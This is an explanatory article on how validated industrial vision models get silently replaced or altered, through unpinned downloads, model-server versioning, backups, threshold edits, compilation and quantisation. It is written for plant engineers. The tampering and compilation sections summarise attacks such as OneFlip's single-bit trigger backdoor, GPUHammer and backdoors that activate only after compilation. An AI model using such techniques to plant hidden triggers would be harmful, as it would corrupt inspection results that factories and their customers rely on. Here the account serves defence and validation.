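# Model swaps after validation and the supply-chain risk of pre-trained vision models in industry

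## How an industrial vision model is built, tested and installed

An industrial vision model is a neural network that analyses camera images from a production line to detect, for example, a crack in a casting, the serial number on a label, or a person inside a robot's cell. What it learns in training is stored in a file as weights, which are millions of numbers adjusted during training. A plant usually tests a model once, in a documented acceptance test called validation, and then runs it for years. The plant trusts the model during that time because it assumes that validation would have revealed any serious fault and that the model on the line is still the one it tested, but either assumption can be wrong.

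Plants often start from a network that someone else has trained. They take its backbone, the part that turns an image into features, which are lists of numbers describing what is where in the picture. ResNet-50 is a common choice. According to the *resnet50* documentation for PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, it has 25,557,032 weights in a 97.8 MB file. It was trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories, such as tench, goldfish and great white shark. A foundry can reuse the backbone because its layers respond to edges, textures and outlines, which castings also have.

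Fine-tuning adapts the backbone to the plant. Engineers replace the last layer, the one with the thousand categories, with a new one for their own defect types and continue training on their own images. Some fine-tuned models keep more of the original weights than others. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a system in series production at Bosch in India that inspects fuel injector needles with two networks. Training could change every weight in one network, but in the other it updated only the backbone's final block and the new output layer. The rest of that backbone was frozen, so most of the network's weights are still identical to those in the public file.

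### An invented example: cast housings in 12 plants

This section uses the example of an invented company that casts pump housings in 12 plants, with one inspection line in each. Its steps for building, testing and installing a vision model all have real counterparts.

Its central engineering team downloads a ResNet-50 weight file from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face or NVIDIA NGC that hosts pre-trained models. The team fine-tunes the backbone on several thousand photographs of its own housings. This produces a new weight file for a classifier that gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for "defective". The team then exports the classifier to ONNX, an open file format that stores a model as a graph of mathematical operations, with the learned numbers included as constants. According to the ONNX documentation, the production computer then needs only a program that can execute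 the graph, not the software used for training.

All 12 plants receive the ONNX file, and each line computer compiles it into an engine, which NVIDIA defines as an optimised executable for a specific deployment configuration. By default, an engine works only on the type of device that built it, according to NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility*. This restriction matters because the training machine and the line computer can be quite different. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for inspecting medicine vials that was trained on a server with 40 GB of graphics memory and runs on a line computer with half as much.

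Two groups of settings come with the model and are easy to forget because neither looks like part of it. One is the preprocessing, which is how the software resizes, crops and rescales a photograph before the network receives it. PyTorch offers two versions of its ResNet-50 weights, with the same number of weights and the same file size. The software resizes the image to 256 pixels for the older version and 232 for the newer one, then cuts out the central 224 in both cases. On a square photograph, the 256 setting keeps 87.5 per cent of the width and the 232 setting keeps nearly 97 per cent. A crack near the rim of a housing could therefore be visible at 232 but cropped out at 256, and a scratch appears about a tenth longer at 256. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* says that the wrong preprocessing may lower accuracy or give incorrect outputs.

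The other setting is the reject threshold, the score above which the line rejects a housing. The company sets it at 0.50. It then runs its full acceptance test only at the lead plant, and the other eleven plants install the model based on that result.

### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

The housing company chose a classifier. A detector works similarly but also marks the defect's location in the image. Both need to be trained on images of defects, and a well-run production line produces few defects. Krishnaraj and Chopade had 1,099 images of their most common defect and 27 of their rarest.

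An anomaly detector avoids the shortage by learning only what good parts look like. The best-known design is PatchCore, from Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*. It uses a backbone trained on ImageNet and changes none of its weights. The engineers run images of good parts through the backbone and read the features from its middle layers, because the last layers are too specific to the categories in ImageNet. PatchCore averages the features at each position with those of its neighbours, which gives a list of numbers describing a small patch of the image. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a system built on PatchCore in which an image gives 784 patches of 1,536 numbers each. The patches go into a memory bank, and a selection step reduces the bank to as little as 1 per cent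 of its size while keeping the variety of patches in it.

On the line, the software cuts a new image into patches in the same way and looks up the nearest entry in the bank for each one. The score of the image is the distance of its worst patch:

score(image) = max over patches *p* of ( min over bank entries *m* of ‖*p* − *m*‖ )

Roth and colleagues also raise the score slightly when the nearest entry is itself unusual. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system rejects the part. On MVTec AD, a public set of photographs of industrial products and materials, PatchCore misjudged 42 of 1,725 test images. That figure assumes the threshold that works best on those same images, which a plant cannot know in advance.

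The main limit Roth and colleagues name is that the method works only as well as the pre-trained features transfer to the product. To address this, *Anomalous PatchCore* (Koshil, Wegener and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the backbone with a few defective samples and detected more anomalies on the same benchmark. The original PatchCore leaves the third-party file unchanged. If the housing company had chosen it, all 12 plants would be running the exact weights from the hub, and those weights alone would determine which patches count as close to normal.

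### Which borrowed weights to start from

*Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues, 2026), from the tyre maker Michelin and the Université Clermont Auvergne, illustrates current practice well. It compares two sets of pre-trained weights for the same network, ConvNeXt-T, and uses a ResNet-50 as the conventional baseline. One set came from training the network to classify the labelled photographs in ImageNet. The other came from DINOv3, a family of models trained on a huge collection of unlabelled web images; for this set, ConvNeXt-T had learned to imitate a much larger network. The paper tests ConvNeXt-T both with the backbone frozen, so that only the layers on top of it learn, and with the whole network fine-tuned.

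The four datasets are steel surfaces from the producer Severstal (5,332 training images), rubber rings (158), X-ray images of castings (706), and aerial photographs of aircraft (4,474), which serve as a proxy for small objects on large backgrounds. Scores run from 0 to 100, but each column uses a slightly different measure, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Backbone and pre-training | Backbone weights | Steel | Rubber rings | Aerial | X-ray castings |
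|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | fine-tuned | 63.28 | 73.87 | 78.39 | 24.42 |
| ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet | frozen | 62.04 | 73.25 | 72.89 | 21.32 |
| ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet | fine-tuned | 62.97 | 73.26 | 82.88 | 29.74 |
| ConvNeXt-T, DINOv3 | frozen | 62.40 | 72.32 | 70.36 | 7.88 |
| ConvNeXt-T, DINOv3 | fine-tuned | 64.01 | 75.60 | 84.50 | 27.84 |

Fine-tuned DINOv3 weights scored highest on the three sets of ordinary photographs, 0.7 to 1.7 points above the next best. I would not rely much on the gaps for steel and rubber rings, because each result comes from a single training run and the rubber rings had only 39 images for checking.

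 On the X-ray castings the order flips, and there the frozen DINOv3 weights nearly fail, at 7.88 against 21.32 for ImageNet.

All twenty results come from models that started with weights somebody else had trained. The study did not train any model from random weights, so it cannot show how much a plant would lose without pre-trained ones. Gharbage and colleagues give the usual reason for using them, which is that labelled defect images are costly and specific to each application, and pre-trained weights reduce the risk that a network merely memorises the few it gets. A maker with more images can do without pre-trained weights. Ferrari and colleagues designed their own network and trained it on 2,815,200 image patches, all cut from repeated photographs of 782 strips of good vials. This approach is harder for a plant with only 158 pictures of rubber rings.

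### What an acceptance test measures

An inspection system can pass a defective part (a missed defect) or reject a good one (a false reject). According to *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026), missed defects are generally more serious in X-ray hazelnut sorting because a mouldy kernel may reach the customer, while a false reject wastes product or requires a second inspection. Lowering the threshold for rejecting a part catches more defects but also scraps more good parts. The study therefore recommends setting the threshold again on independent production lots before a system goes live.

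Two ratios express the result:

- defect recall = defective parts rejected ÷ all defective parts
- false reject rate = good parts rejected ÷ all good parts

Krishnaraj and Chopade measured both on 380 needles, 104 of them defective. When a single detection in any view was enough to reject a needle, the system caught all 104 but also rejected 159 of the 276 good ones, a false reject rate of 57.6 per cent. They then added rules from the factory's existing quality standards, for example one that tolerates marks of up to 28 × 28 pixels in certain places. False rejects fell to 30, or 10.9 per cent, and the system still caught all 104. The weights were identical in both cases, so a plant that recorded only its weight file would have no record of the rules that made this system usable.

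The same evaluation shows that testing the whole system can give very different results from testing the network alone. The network for the needle's seat found only 37 per cent of the marked defects on single images. But the station photographs each seat from 18 angles, and a defect hidden by a reflection in one view may be visible in another.

Ferrari and colleagues report a formal acceptance rule. The customer supplied a kit of 141 defective and 120 good products, and each went through the machine ten times. A product counted as correctly judged only if the machine got it right at least seven times. To be accepted, the machine had to do at least as well as human inspectors on the same kit. It judged 96.4 per cent correctly.

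There is no universal pass mark. The German engineers' association VDI (2017) publishes a standard for such tests but considers a general scheme hardly possible because the systems vary so much. Each system is instead judged against the performance that its supplier and user have agreed on. *VDMA announces VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 Part 3 machine vision standard* (2017) explains that they can check this performance with a catalogue of sample parts or with parts from current production. A later part of the standard (VDI, 2020) covers sampling plans and acceptance limits.

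For the invented housing company, the test at the lead plant covered less of the chain than its certificate might suggest:

| Artefact | Origin | Did the acceptance test exercise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone weight file | model hub | only through what fine-tuning left of it |
| Fine-tuned weight file | central team | indirectly, through the lead plant's engine |
| ONNX file | central team | indirectly, through the lead plant's engine |
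| Engine at the lead plant | lead plant's line computer | yes |
| Engines at the other 11 plants | their own line computers | no |
| Preprocessing settings | central team, copied to each line | the lead plant's copy |
| Reject threshold | central team, copied to each line | the lead plant's copy |

### Hashes, and two separate problems

To know later whether a file is still the same one, engineers use a hash, a short number that a program computes from a file and that changes if any byte of the file changes. With SHA-256, a common method, the 97.8 MB of a ResNet-50 file come down to 64 characters. If the company writes down the hash of its ONNX file on the day of the test, anyone can compute it again a year later and compare. (A signature goes further and ties the hash to the identity of a signer.)

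Comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical, but not whether the model is good. A file with a different hash may still behave exactly as before. For example, ONNX files have room for a written description of the model, and correcting a typo there changes the hash.

Suppose the weight file on the hub had a flaw from the start that appears only on images unlike any in the acceptance test. Fine-tuning does not remove the flaw, the model passes the lead plant's test, and 12 plants install it. Every hash matches the record because the recorded hashes were taken from the flawed model. If the same test were run again next year, the model would still pass.

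Now suppose that the backbone was sound and the test was fair. Eight months later, a technician at the ninth plant restores the line computer from an old backup, which also brings back last year's model. This is an accidental model swap. The test result is still true of the model that the lead plant tested, but the ninth plant is no longer using that model to inspect housings. A hash can reveal the swap if somebody recorded the right one and compares it with the hash of the file that is running. That file is an engine that the ninth plant compiled itself, while the hash in the company's records is of the ONNX file, so the two would differ even if the right model were running.

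## How a different model takes the place of the validated one

The technician at the ninth plant swapped the model by accident, and the line kept running because the surrounding software only passes in an image of a fixed size and receives a score between 0 and 1. Any network with the same input and output will run in its place. Programmers often make use of this. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of 401 open-source projects that use pre-trained models, found that 149 (37 per cent) had models that could replace one another without any change to the surrounding code. In one of them, an image project called UMR, a single setting selects the network from a list that includes VGG16, AlexNet, ResNet and SqueezeNet.

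Inspection software tends to stop with an error when a model is missing or has the wrong shape, but to keep running when a different model with the right shape has replaced the validated one.

### Names that move

A program usually loads a pre-trained model by name, and the file behind that name can change. Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, a folder with a saved history of changes. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the download function fetches the newest version from the main branch by default. To get a particular version, a programmer has to specify its branch, tag or commit (a saved state of the repository). Fixing the version in this way is called pinning.

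Suppose the publisher of a backbone uploads new weights. The housing company does nothing, and its download script and the model's name stay the same. The layers and output format most likely do too. The script downloads the new weights successfully, so no error message appears. In Hugging Face's examples, the file is saved in a folder named after the commit, so an engineer can look up later which version a computer received, but only if someone thinks to check.

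A tag such as "v1.0.0" does not guarantee the same files, because the publisher, or anyone who has taken over the publisher's account, can put different files behind it. Bandit, a program that searches Python code for security weaknesses, covers this in its rule *B615*. The rule lists downloads that name only a tag, the main branch, or no version as unsafe, and recommends pinning to a commit.

With PyTorch, the same name can refer to different weights after the plant updates its own software. The library offers the two sets of ResNet-50 weights described earlier, and DEFAULT refers to the best available set. That is currently the newer one, but according to PyTorch it may change from one version of the library to the next. On the ImageNet benchmark, the older set classifies 76.13 per cent of the images correctly and the newer one 80.86 per cent.

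Routine clean-up of old code can change the model. Older programs request weights with "pretrained=True", for which PyTorch loads the older set. The setting is deprecated and produces a warning. A programmer who removes the warning by writing DEFAULT instead also changes the weights, and the new file loads without an error. PyTorch supplies matching preprocessing with each set, so a program that reads it from there will switch that too. If the engineers hard-coded the old resize setting, the new weights will receive images prepared for the old ones.

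The model a computer runs can also depend on when it downloaded the weights. PyTorch downloads weights when a program creates the model and keeps them in a cache folder. The housing company could have chosen PatchCore, the anomaly detector that uses a third-party backbone unchanged, and had each line computer download the backbone at its first start. If one computer failed in the third year, its replacement would have an empty cache and a newer version of PyTorch. It would download whichever weights DEFAULT then referred to, while the other 11 plants kept the old file.

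The effect of the swap depends on whether the software keeps the old memory bank, PatchCore's store of features from good parts, or builds a new one. If the technician copies the old bank across, the software compares features from one network with features from another. Both sets of features have the same length, so the calculation runs, but the distances no longer measure how unusual a casting is. The line would probably start rejecting many good housings, and someone would investigate. If the software builds a new bank from stored photographs of good housings, the line appears to work normally, but its scores come from a network that nobody tested, and the company chose the threshold for the old network.

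The classifier that the company installed is less exposed because its ONNX file contains the weights and downloads nothing. The risk arises when the central team reruns the training script a year later to add 50 new photographs. The model name in the script may by then refer to a different backbone, so the team may change the backbone while believing it has changed only the training images.

A model can also have two official sources whose contents differ. Developers often keep the training code on GitHub and publish the weights on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compares the two sites for 325 families of language models. Changes on GitHub appeared on Hugging Face after 15.82 days on average, and some never did. The Hugging Face copy of one Indonesian model went unchanged for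 three months in 2020 while its developers kept working on GitHub, where they also changed the base model in the code. These figures are for language models, but a plant that tests a vision model from one site and installs it from another runs the same kind of risk.

### How many projects pin the version

*Software Dependencies 2.0* found a fixed model version in only 47 of its 401 open-source projects, or 12 per cent. The sample is fairly relevant to factory vision, since 136 of the 381 different models were vision models and ResNet was the second most common family. The study found all 47 fixed versions in the program code and none in configuration files or documentation. In 236 projects, the models were not even named outside the code, so a quality engineer who read only the documentation would not learn which network the project contains.

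Two other studies, both about language models, class the same omission as a "code smell", a programming habit that causes no immediate fault but makes trouble likely. A program can request "gpt-4o", an unpinned name that the provider may redirect to a newer model, or "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which always refers to the same model. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) found unpinned names in 72 of 200 projects (36 per cent). *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) found them in 381 of 692 projects (55 per cent), at 15,100 places in the code.

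The rise from 36 to 55 per cent does not establish a trend, because both samples include 100 projects from the same earlier collection but the rest came from different searches. The counts also contain errors. In a hand-checked sample, about 87 per cent of the 2026 tool's alerts for unpinned versions were correct, and the tool found about 86 per cent of the real cases. It reads one file at a time, so it can flag a project that fixes the version in another file.

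These numbers don't measure how many factory lines are exposed, because a plant can fix the version without pinning it by downloading the weight file once and always loading it from its own server. They are still a reason not to assume that a supplier's software pins its models unless the supplier can show that it does.

### Changes made by a supplier

Some plants do not have a copy of the model. The line sends each photograph to a supplier's server, which returns a verdict. If the supplier installs a new model, the web address, login and answer format can all stay the same. The plant has no model file to hash. Its acceptance certificate may name the service, but that name can later refer to a different model.

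With remote retraining, the model runs in the plant but the supplier maintains it. The supplier collects images from the line, trains on them and sends back new weights, perhaps every month. Everyone involved may see this as an improvement, and often it is. A new defect type that the old model missed is a good reason to retrain. But the documented acceptance test was done on the old weights, and a service report that reads "model optimised" gives the plant little reason to repeat it.

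*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often software makers change the models in their products and whether they document the changes. It covers 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects. It compares each release with the previous one, starting from when a project first used a pre-trained model, for a total of 2,814 comparisons. For reference, it does the same for software libraries.

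| | Pre-trained models | Software libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Release transitions with a change | 406 of 2,814 (14.4%) | 1,073 of 2,814 (38.1%) |
| Changes that were additions | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Changes that were removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Changes from one product to another | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Changes that were version updates | not measurable | 38.9% |
| Changes with documentation | 37.9% | 66.7% (sample of 420) |

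Most model changes were additions, which need not affect a model that is already in use. Developers replaced one model with another in only 25 of the 2,814 transitions. They documented 75 per cent of these replacements, a higher share than for other changes. On these figures alone, it looks uncommon for a supplier to quietly exchange one named model for another.

The table's fifth row has a gap because the study could not count version updates for models, although these were the most common kind of library change. The study tracked models by name, and only 86 of the 539 models had any sign of a version in their names. New weights under an old name leave the code unchanged, so the method cannot detect them. The 406 transitions are therefore a minimum, and the missing cases are the ones that matter most to a plant with a validated model.

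When developers documented a change, they mostly did so where a customer would not see it. Of the 417 written records that mentioned a change, 41 per cent were commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in the code, and 29 per cent were descriptions of proposed changes. Only 17 per cent were release notes, which are often all that the customer of a closed commercial product gets. Banyongrakkul and colleagues point out that open-source projects may behave differently from industrial suppliers. A supplier under contract to a car maker may well keep better records.

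In 59 per cent of the replacements that developers explained, they wanted to use fewer computing resources or make the software faster. One project replaced a speech model with a smaller one from the same family to save disk space. A supplier whose software has to keep up with a faster production line has a similar reason to choose a smaller network.

### Model servers that load the newest folder

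A model name on a plant's own network can also come to refer to a different model. Larger sites often use a model server, a program that holds several models in memory and answers requests from many cameras. A shared folder holds the models, with a numbered subfolder for each version.

OpenVINO Model Server is one such program. By default it serves only the latest version, according to OpenVINO's *Model Version Policy*, and it checks for new subfolders every second. When one appears, it switches to the model in the subfolder with the highest number. Suppose the housing company is running version 7, and an engineer archives last year's model next to it in a subfolder called "2025". Since 2025 is higher than 7, the server would switch to the old model. The cameras would still send their images to the same address and get answers in the same form.

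OpenVINO allows an administrator to list the versions that the server may use, or to switch off the checks for new folders. Either setting would have prevented this swap. But the server does not detect changes to the files of a version that is already loaded. If somebody overwrites the weight file in subfolder 7, the server keeps the old weights in memory, presumably until the next restart.

NVIDIA's Triton server behaves similarly in its standard mode. NVIDIA's *Model Management* explains that Triton loads all models at startup and ignores changes to the folder while it is running. This protects a running line, but a change may not take effect for months. For example, a technician could copy the wrong file into the folder in March, and the wrong model would go live in August, when the server restarts after a power cut. Investigators would then look at what people did in August and could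 miss the mistake made in March.

Triton also has a polling mode in which it checks the folder regularly and replaces a model without interrupting service. NVIDIA advises against this mode in production because Triton may read the folder while someone is still copying files into it. If the new model fails to load, Triton keeps using the old one, so the folder contains a model that is not running.

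In polling mode, Triton also reloads a model when its label file changes. This file maps a classifier's numeric outputs to class names. Swapping two lines in it can switch the labels "scratch" and "porosity" in every result without changing the model's weights. A plant that repairs scratched housings and melts down porous ones would then melt down the scratched housings and try to repair the porous ones.

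### Repairs, backups, recipes and thresholds

Maintenance staff and operators can change which model a line runs without training or downloading one. The four cases below are invented examples set at the housing company.

| Event | Who acts | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spare computer replaces a broken one | maintenance technician | the model goes back to the version on the spare's disk | camera, screen and network address |
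| A technician restores a backup | maintenance technician | model, threshold and any version record on that disk | the fit between these files, which all date from the same day |
| An operator selects the wrong recipe | line operator | the line uses the model and settings for another product | the contents and hashes of all files |
| Someone edits the threshold | shift supervisor | one number | weights, engine and their hashes |

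A spare computer is most dangerous when it works immediately, because it can run an outdated model without anyone noticing. An identical spare prepared two years ago will start normally and run the model from that time. With the line stopped and castings waiting, the technician considers the job done when the green light comes on. If the spare has a different type of processor, the old engine will probably not run and the technician will have to compile a new one, which at least alerts people that something has changed.

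Restoring a line computer from a backup can also hide the fact that the model has changed. If the computer keeps its model's version number in a text file on the same disk, the restore brings back the earlier file along with the earlier model. An auditor who compares the two will find that they agree. Only a record kept somewhere else would show that the restored model is not the validated one.

A recipe is the set of settings that a line loads for one product: the model, the part of the image to inspect, and the threshold. The company casts two housings that differ by a few millimetres at the flange. If an operator picks the wrong recipe, the line inspects one housing with the model for the other. A hash check that only confirms the file is on the list of approved models would not catch this, because the company did approve the model, but for the other housing.

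The threshold is the easiest thing to change, and there is usually pressure to change it. Take a day with 10,000 housings, 100 of them defective. At the validated threshold of 0.50 the line rejects 95 of the defective housings and 300 good ones. The shift supervisor, tired of full scrap bins, raises it to 0.70. Now the line rejects 80 defective housings and 90 good ones:

- defect recall falls from 95 to 80 per cent;
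- the number of rejected parts falls from 395 to 170;
- the number of defective housings that leave the plant rises from 5 to 20.

The supervisor sees the second figure the same evening, but the third may take weeks to emerge through customer complaints. The change looks like an improvement on the plant's daily report, and people rarely investigate improvements. Strictly speaking, this is not a model swap, since every model file is the validated one, but the acceptance test results no longer describe how the line sorts parts.

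### Tampering with cameras, servers and memory

An attacker who wants defective parts to pass, or good ones to fail, can deliberately use most of these routes to swap the model. This requires access to the device, which is too easy to get on some industrial cameras.

The American manufacturer Cognex sells smart cameras, which analyse images on the device. Factories use its products to inspect parts and guide robots. On 18 September 2025 CISA, the United States cybersecurity agency, published *ICSA-25-261-06* (2025), an advisory on Cognex's In-Sight cameras and their software. The security company Nozomi Networks had found nine vulnerabilities in one model, the IS2000M-120.

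One flaw affects a service for managing the camera over the network. According to *CVE-2025-53969 Detail* in NVD, the American government's catalogue of software flaws, the service can change network settings and users' access to the device. CISA's team rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10. The team assumed an attacker who is already on the same or a neighbouring network and has a low-level account, and judged the possible damage to the device's integrity to be high. Another flaw affects the service for firmware upgrades and restarts. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54860 Detail*, an attacker can use it to make that service unreachable, which could block an upgrade but would not install anything.

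Someone who can change users' access could gain the rights of a maintenance engineer, which on an inspection camera normally include loading a different inspection program. This connection is indirect, because neither record describes an attack on a factory or mentions the replacement of an inspection model.

Nozomi Networks reports that Cognex was still selling the affected IS2000M-120 camera but was considering ending support for it and planned no patches. SecurityWeek's *No Patches for Vulnerabilities Allowing Cognex Industrial Camera Hacking* reports that the company advises customers to move to newer products. A plant with a validated inspection station can keep the old camera and isolate it from the rest of the network, or buy a new one that was not part of the original validation.

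Model servers also have management functions. In one of its modes, Triton loads and unloads models on request over the network, and NVIDIA notes that such a request can include its own model configuration. This helps an administrator who manages 12 plants from one desk, but if a plant leaves the function open to the whole office network, anyone on that network can use it. In the standard mode, Triton answers these requests with an error, so an attacker would have to change the files in the folder and wait for a restart.

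A model can also change while its files stay the same. When a production line is running, the computer holds the model's weights in memory as bits, and flipping a single bit can have a large effect or almost none. In the common 32-bit format, a weight of 0.5 changes by about 0.00000006 if its lowest bit flips. If the highest bit of its exponent flips, the weight becomes roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is large enough to swamp everything else the network calculates.

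Bits in memory can flip by accident, but attackers can also flip them deliberately, as two laboratory attacks on image classifiers published in 2025 showed. GPUHammer flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card and reduced accuracy from about 80 per cent to below 1 per cent, which a plant would notice within minutes. OneFlip is more worrying for inspection because it changed one carefully chosen bit and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, but made the model give the attacker's answer whenever a certain pattern appeared in the image. Both attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same machine as the model, which is difficult on a closed line computer and easier on a shared server. Neither attack changes the weight file on the disk, so its hash stays correct, and a restart reloads the original weights and removes the evidence.

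## How conversion for the factory computer changes a model

A model can also change without an attacker or a mistake, because a plant has to convert it before the line computer can run it. Each conversion alters the arithmetic slightly, although the housing company's weight file, ONNX file and 12 engines are all meant to do the same calculation. These differences can change the verdict on a housing whose score is close to the threshold.

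### From weight file to engine

Conversion starts with the export to ONNX. If the network uses a specialised operation, the exporter may have to rebuild it from several standard ones. *Efficient 3D Gaussian Head Avatars for Edge Devices* (2026) describes this happening with a network that draws human heads. The exported version drew almost the same pictures as the original. The slight differences were mostly along sharp edges, and the paper magnifies them tenfold to make them visible.

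The compiler then fuses layers, which means that it merges neighbouring operations into one. This saves the processor from writing an intermediate result to memory and reading it back. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example with two operations. The first turns an input x into 0.1x + 0.3. The second subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1.0. The compiler works out the constants in advance and puts a single operation in their place:

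((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 → 0.1x + 0.2

In algebra the two sides are equal, but a computer rounds after every step. Take an imaginary machine that keeps only three significant digits, and an input of 7.77:

- The original version computes 0.777 + 0.3 = 1.077, rounds this to 1.08, and subtracts 0.1 to get 0.98.
- The fused version computes 0.777 + 0.2 = 0.977.

The order of a sum matters for the same reason. On the three-digit machine, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real networks mostly use a 32-bit format called FP32, which keeps about seven digits, so the differences are far smaller. But they have many more chances to arise, because some layers of ResNet-50 add 4,608 products for every number they output. A graphics processor adds these products in groups and then adds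 the subtotals, and a different grouping can change the last digits.

An engineer can also store the numbers less precisely, which makes the engine smaller and usually faster. The 16-bit format FP16 keeps about three digits, while INT8 allows only 256 different values. As *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) explains, the software maps each number to an 8-bit integer using a scale and a zero point (the integer that stands for 0). This is called quantisation. Suppose the values in one layer run from 0 to 5.1. The 256 levels are then 0.02 apart, so 2.000 and 2.009 both become level 100, and a value of 7.0 becomes 5.1, the highest value the levels can represent.

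The range usually comes from calibration, in which the software runs a few hundred sample images through the network and records which values occur. If the housing company's samples include no casting with a glaring reflection, the engine may cut off the high values such a reflection produces. The sample images should not come from the acceptance test, since the test would no longer be independent. For a fruit detector, *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) took its calibration images only from the training images.

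INT8 speeds up some computers and slows others. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same ResNet-50 on several processors. On the main processor of an NVIDIA Jetson board, a small computer common in machines and vehicles, INT8 cut the time per image from 38 to 18 milliseconds. On a desktop Core i9 without the right instructions for 8-bit arithmetic, the time rose from 9 to 16 milliseconds. Plants with different computers therefore have reason to choose different precisions for the same model.

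The last step is kernel selection. A kernel is a small program that carries out one layer on a graphics processor, and several kernels can usually do the same job. TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler, times them on the actual device and picks the fastest. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, other work on the processor and changes in its clock speed affect the timing, so a second build may pick a different kernel, which may add numbers in a different order.

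### Three kinds of equivalence

Chen and colleagues define three standards for comparing a compiled model with its original:

- **Semantic equivalence:** for every possible input, both models give exactly the same scores.
- **Decision equivalence:** for every possible input, both models choose the same label, although the scores may differ.
- **Observable decision equivalence:** both models choose the same label for every input in a finite sample.

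A plant can check the last of these only by testing. Nobody can test every possible image, because a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers.

Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three compilers, for both a main processor and a graphics card. They then ran 100 randomly chosen test images through each of the 18 compiled models. The scores always differed from the original model's, by at most about one millionth, but no label changed. The compilers therefore failed to achieve semantic equivalence but did achieve decision equivalence on the sample.

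However, if compilation changed one decision in every hundred, a sample of 100 would still show no change more than a third of the time. On the full test sets in the same paper, ordinary compiled models agreed with their originals on 99.94 to 100 per cent of images, so at most about 6 decisions in 10,000 changed.

Chen and colleagues also looked for inputs that break decision equivalence in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. They started from ordinary photographs and adjusted the pixels until a model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that a difference in the last digits could change which was higher. For 31 of the 100 models, they found inputs whose label changed after compilation. Because these inputs came from a deliberate search, the result does not show how often a normal photograph in a plant would be affected. An attacker can also give a model a backdoor that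 activates only after compilation.

### Engines built repeatedly from the same model

The housing company compiles the same ONNX file 12 times, so it also matters whether the engines agree. *Demystifying TensorRT*, a 2021 paper by Shafi, Rai and colleagues, reports an early measurement. They built three engines from each of several networks on two types of Jetson board, then compared 60,000 predictions. Where engines from the same board disagreed, they did so on 105 to 497 predictions, which the study gives as 0.1 to 0.8 per cent.

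Some pairs of engines agreed on every image. Two of the three ResNet-18 engines on the smaller board did, while the third differed from each of them on 105 images. A plant that built two engines and found no difference could easily conclude that rebuilding is harmless, even though the next engine might give different results.

There are two reasons not to transfer these rates directly to a factory. First, the figure of 60,000 matches the size of the study's set of deliberately corrupted photographs, which are probably harder to classify than pictures from a well-lit line. Second, the unoptimised ResNet-18 was wrong on 55 per cent of clean images, but the TensorRT engines were wrong on only 36 per cent. Rounding a finished network's weights should not remove a third of its errors, so it is more likely that the two versions received differently prepared images or differed in some other part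 of the set-up. Shafi and colleagues suggest instead that the original model was overfitted and that optimisation reduced this.

A later study from the same group supports this suspicion. In Shafi, Pandit and colleagues' *Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, the unoptimised ResNet-18 and its TensorRT version both classify 71.96 per cent of the images correctly, so the gap has disappeared.

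The later study also traces the disagreements to kernel selection. In one build, the fastest kernel for a certain layer was faster than an alternative by about a tenth. In another build on the same kind of board, the alternative was faster by about 0.2 per cent, so TensorRT chose it instead. When the engines were built in FP32 rather than FP16, most pairs still disagreed, on 85 to 347 predictions. When the researchers saved the list of chosen kernels and made TensorRT reuse it, all disagreements disappeared.

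Two open-source compilers in the study, AutoTVM and AutoScheduler, produced engines that always agreed with one another, but their accuracy was lower. ResNet-50 fell from 78.82 per cent to 77.20 per cent with AutoTVM, so at least 1.6 per cent of the labels differed from the original model's. Twelve engines can therefore agree perfectly and still all differ from the model that the central team tested.

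### How much depends on precision

Newer measurements separate the effect of precision from that of the compiler. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted a ResNet-50 with four common tools and compared the converted models' decisions on 7,854 photographs with those of the PyTorch original.

| Conversion of ResNet-50 | Changed decisions | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
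|---|---|---|
| Strict FP32, six versions | 0 | 0 |
| TensorRT with default settings | 1 image (0.01%) | at most 0.01 |
| TensorRT, FP16 | 10 images (0.13%) | at most 0.13 |
| LiteRT, INT8 | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| ExecuTorch, INT8 | 2.48% | −0.48 |
| ONNX Runtime, INT8 | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| TensorRT, INT8 | 8.11% | −1.86 |

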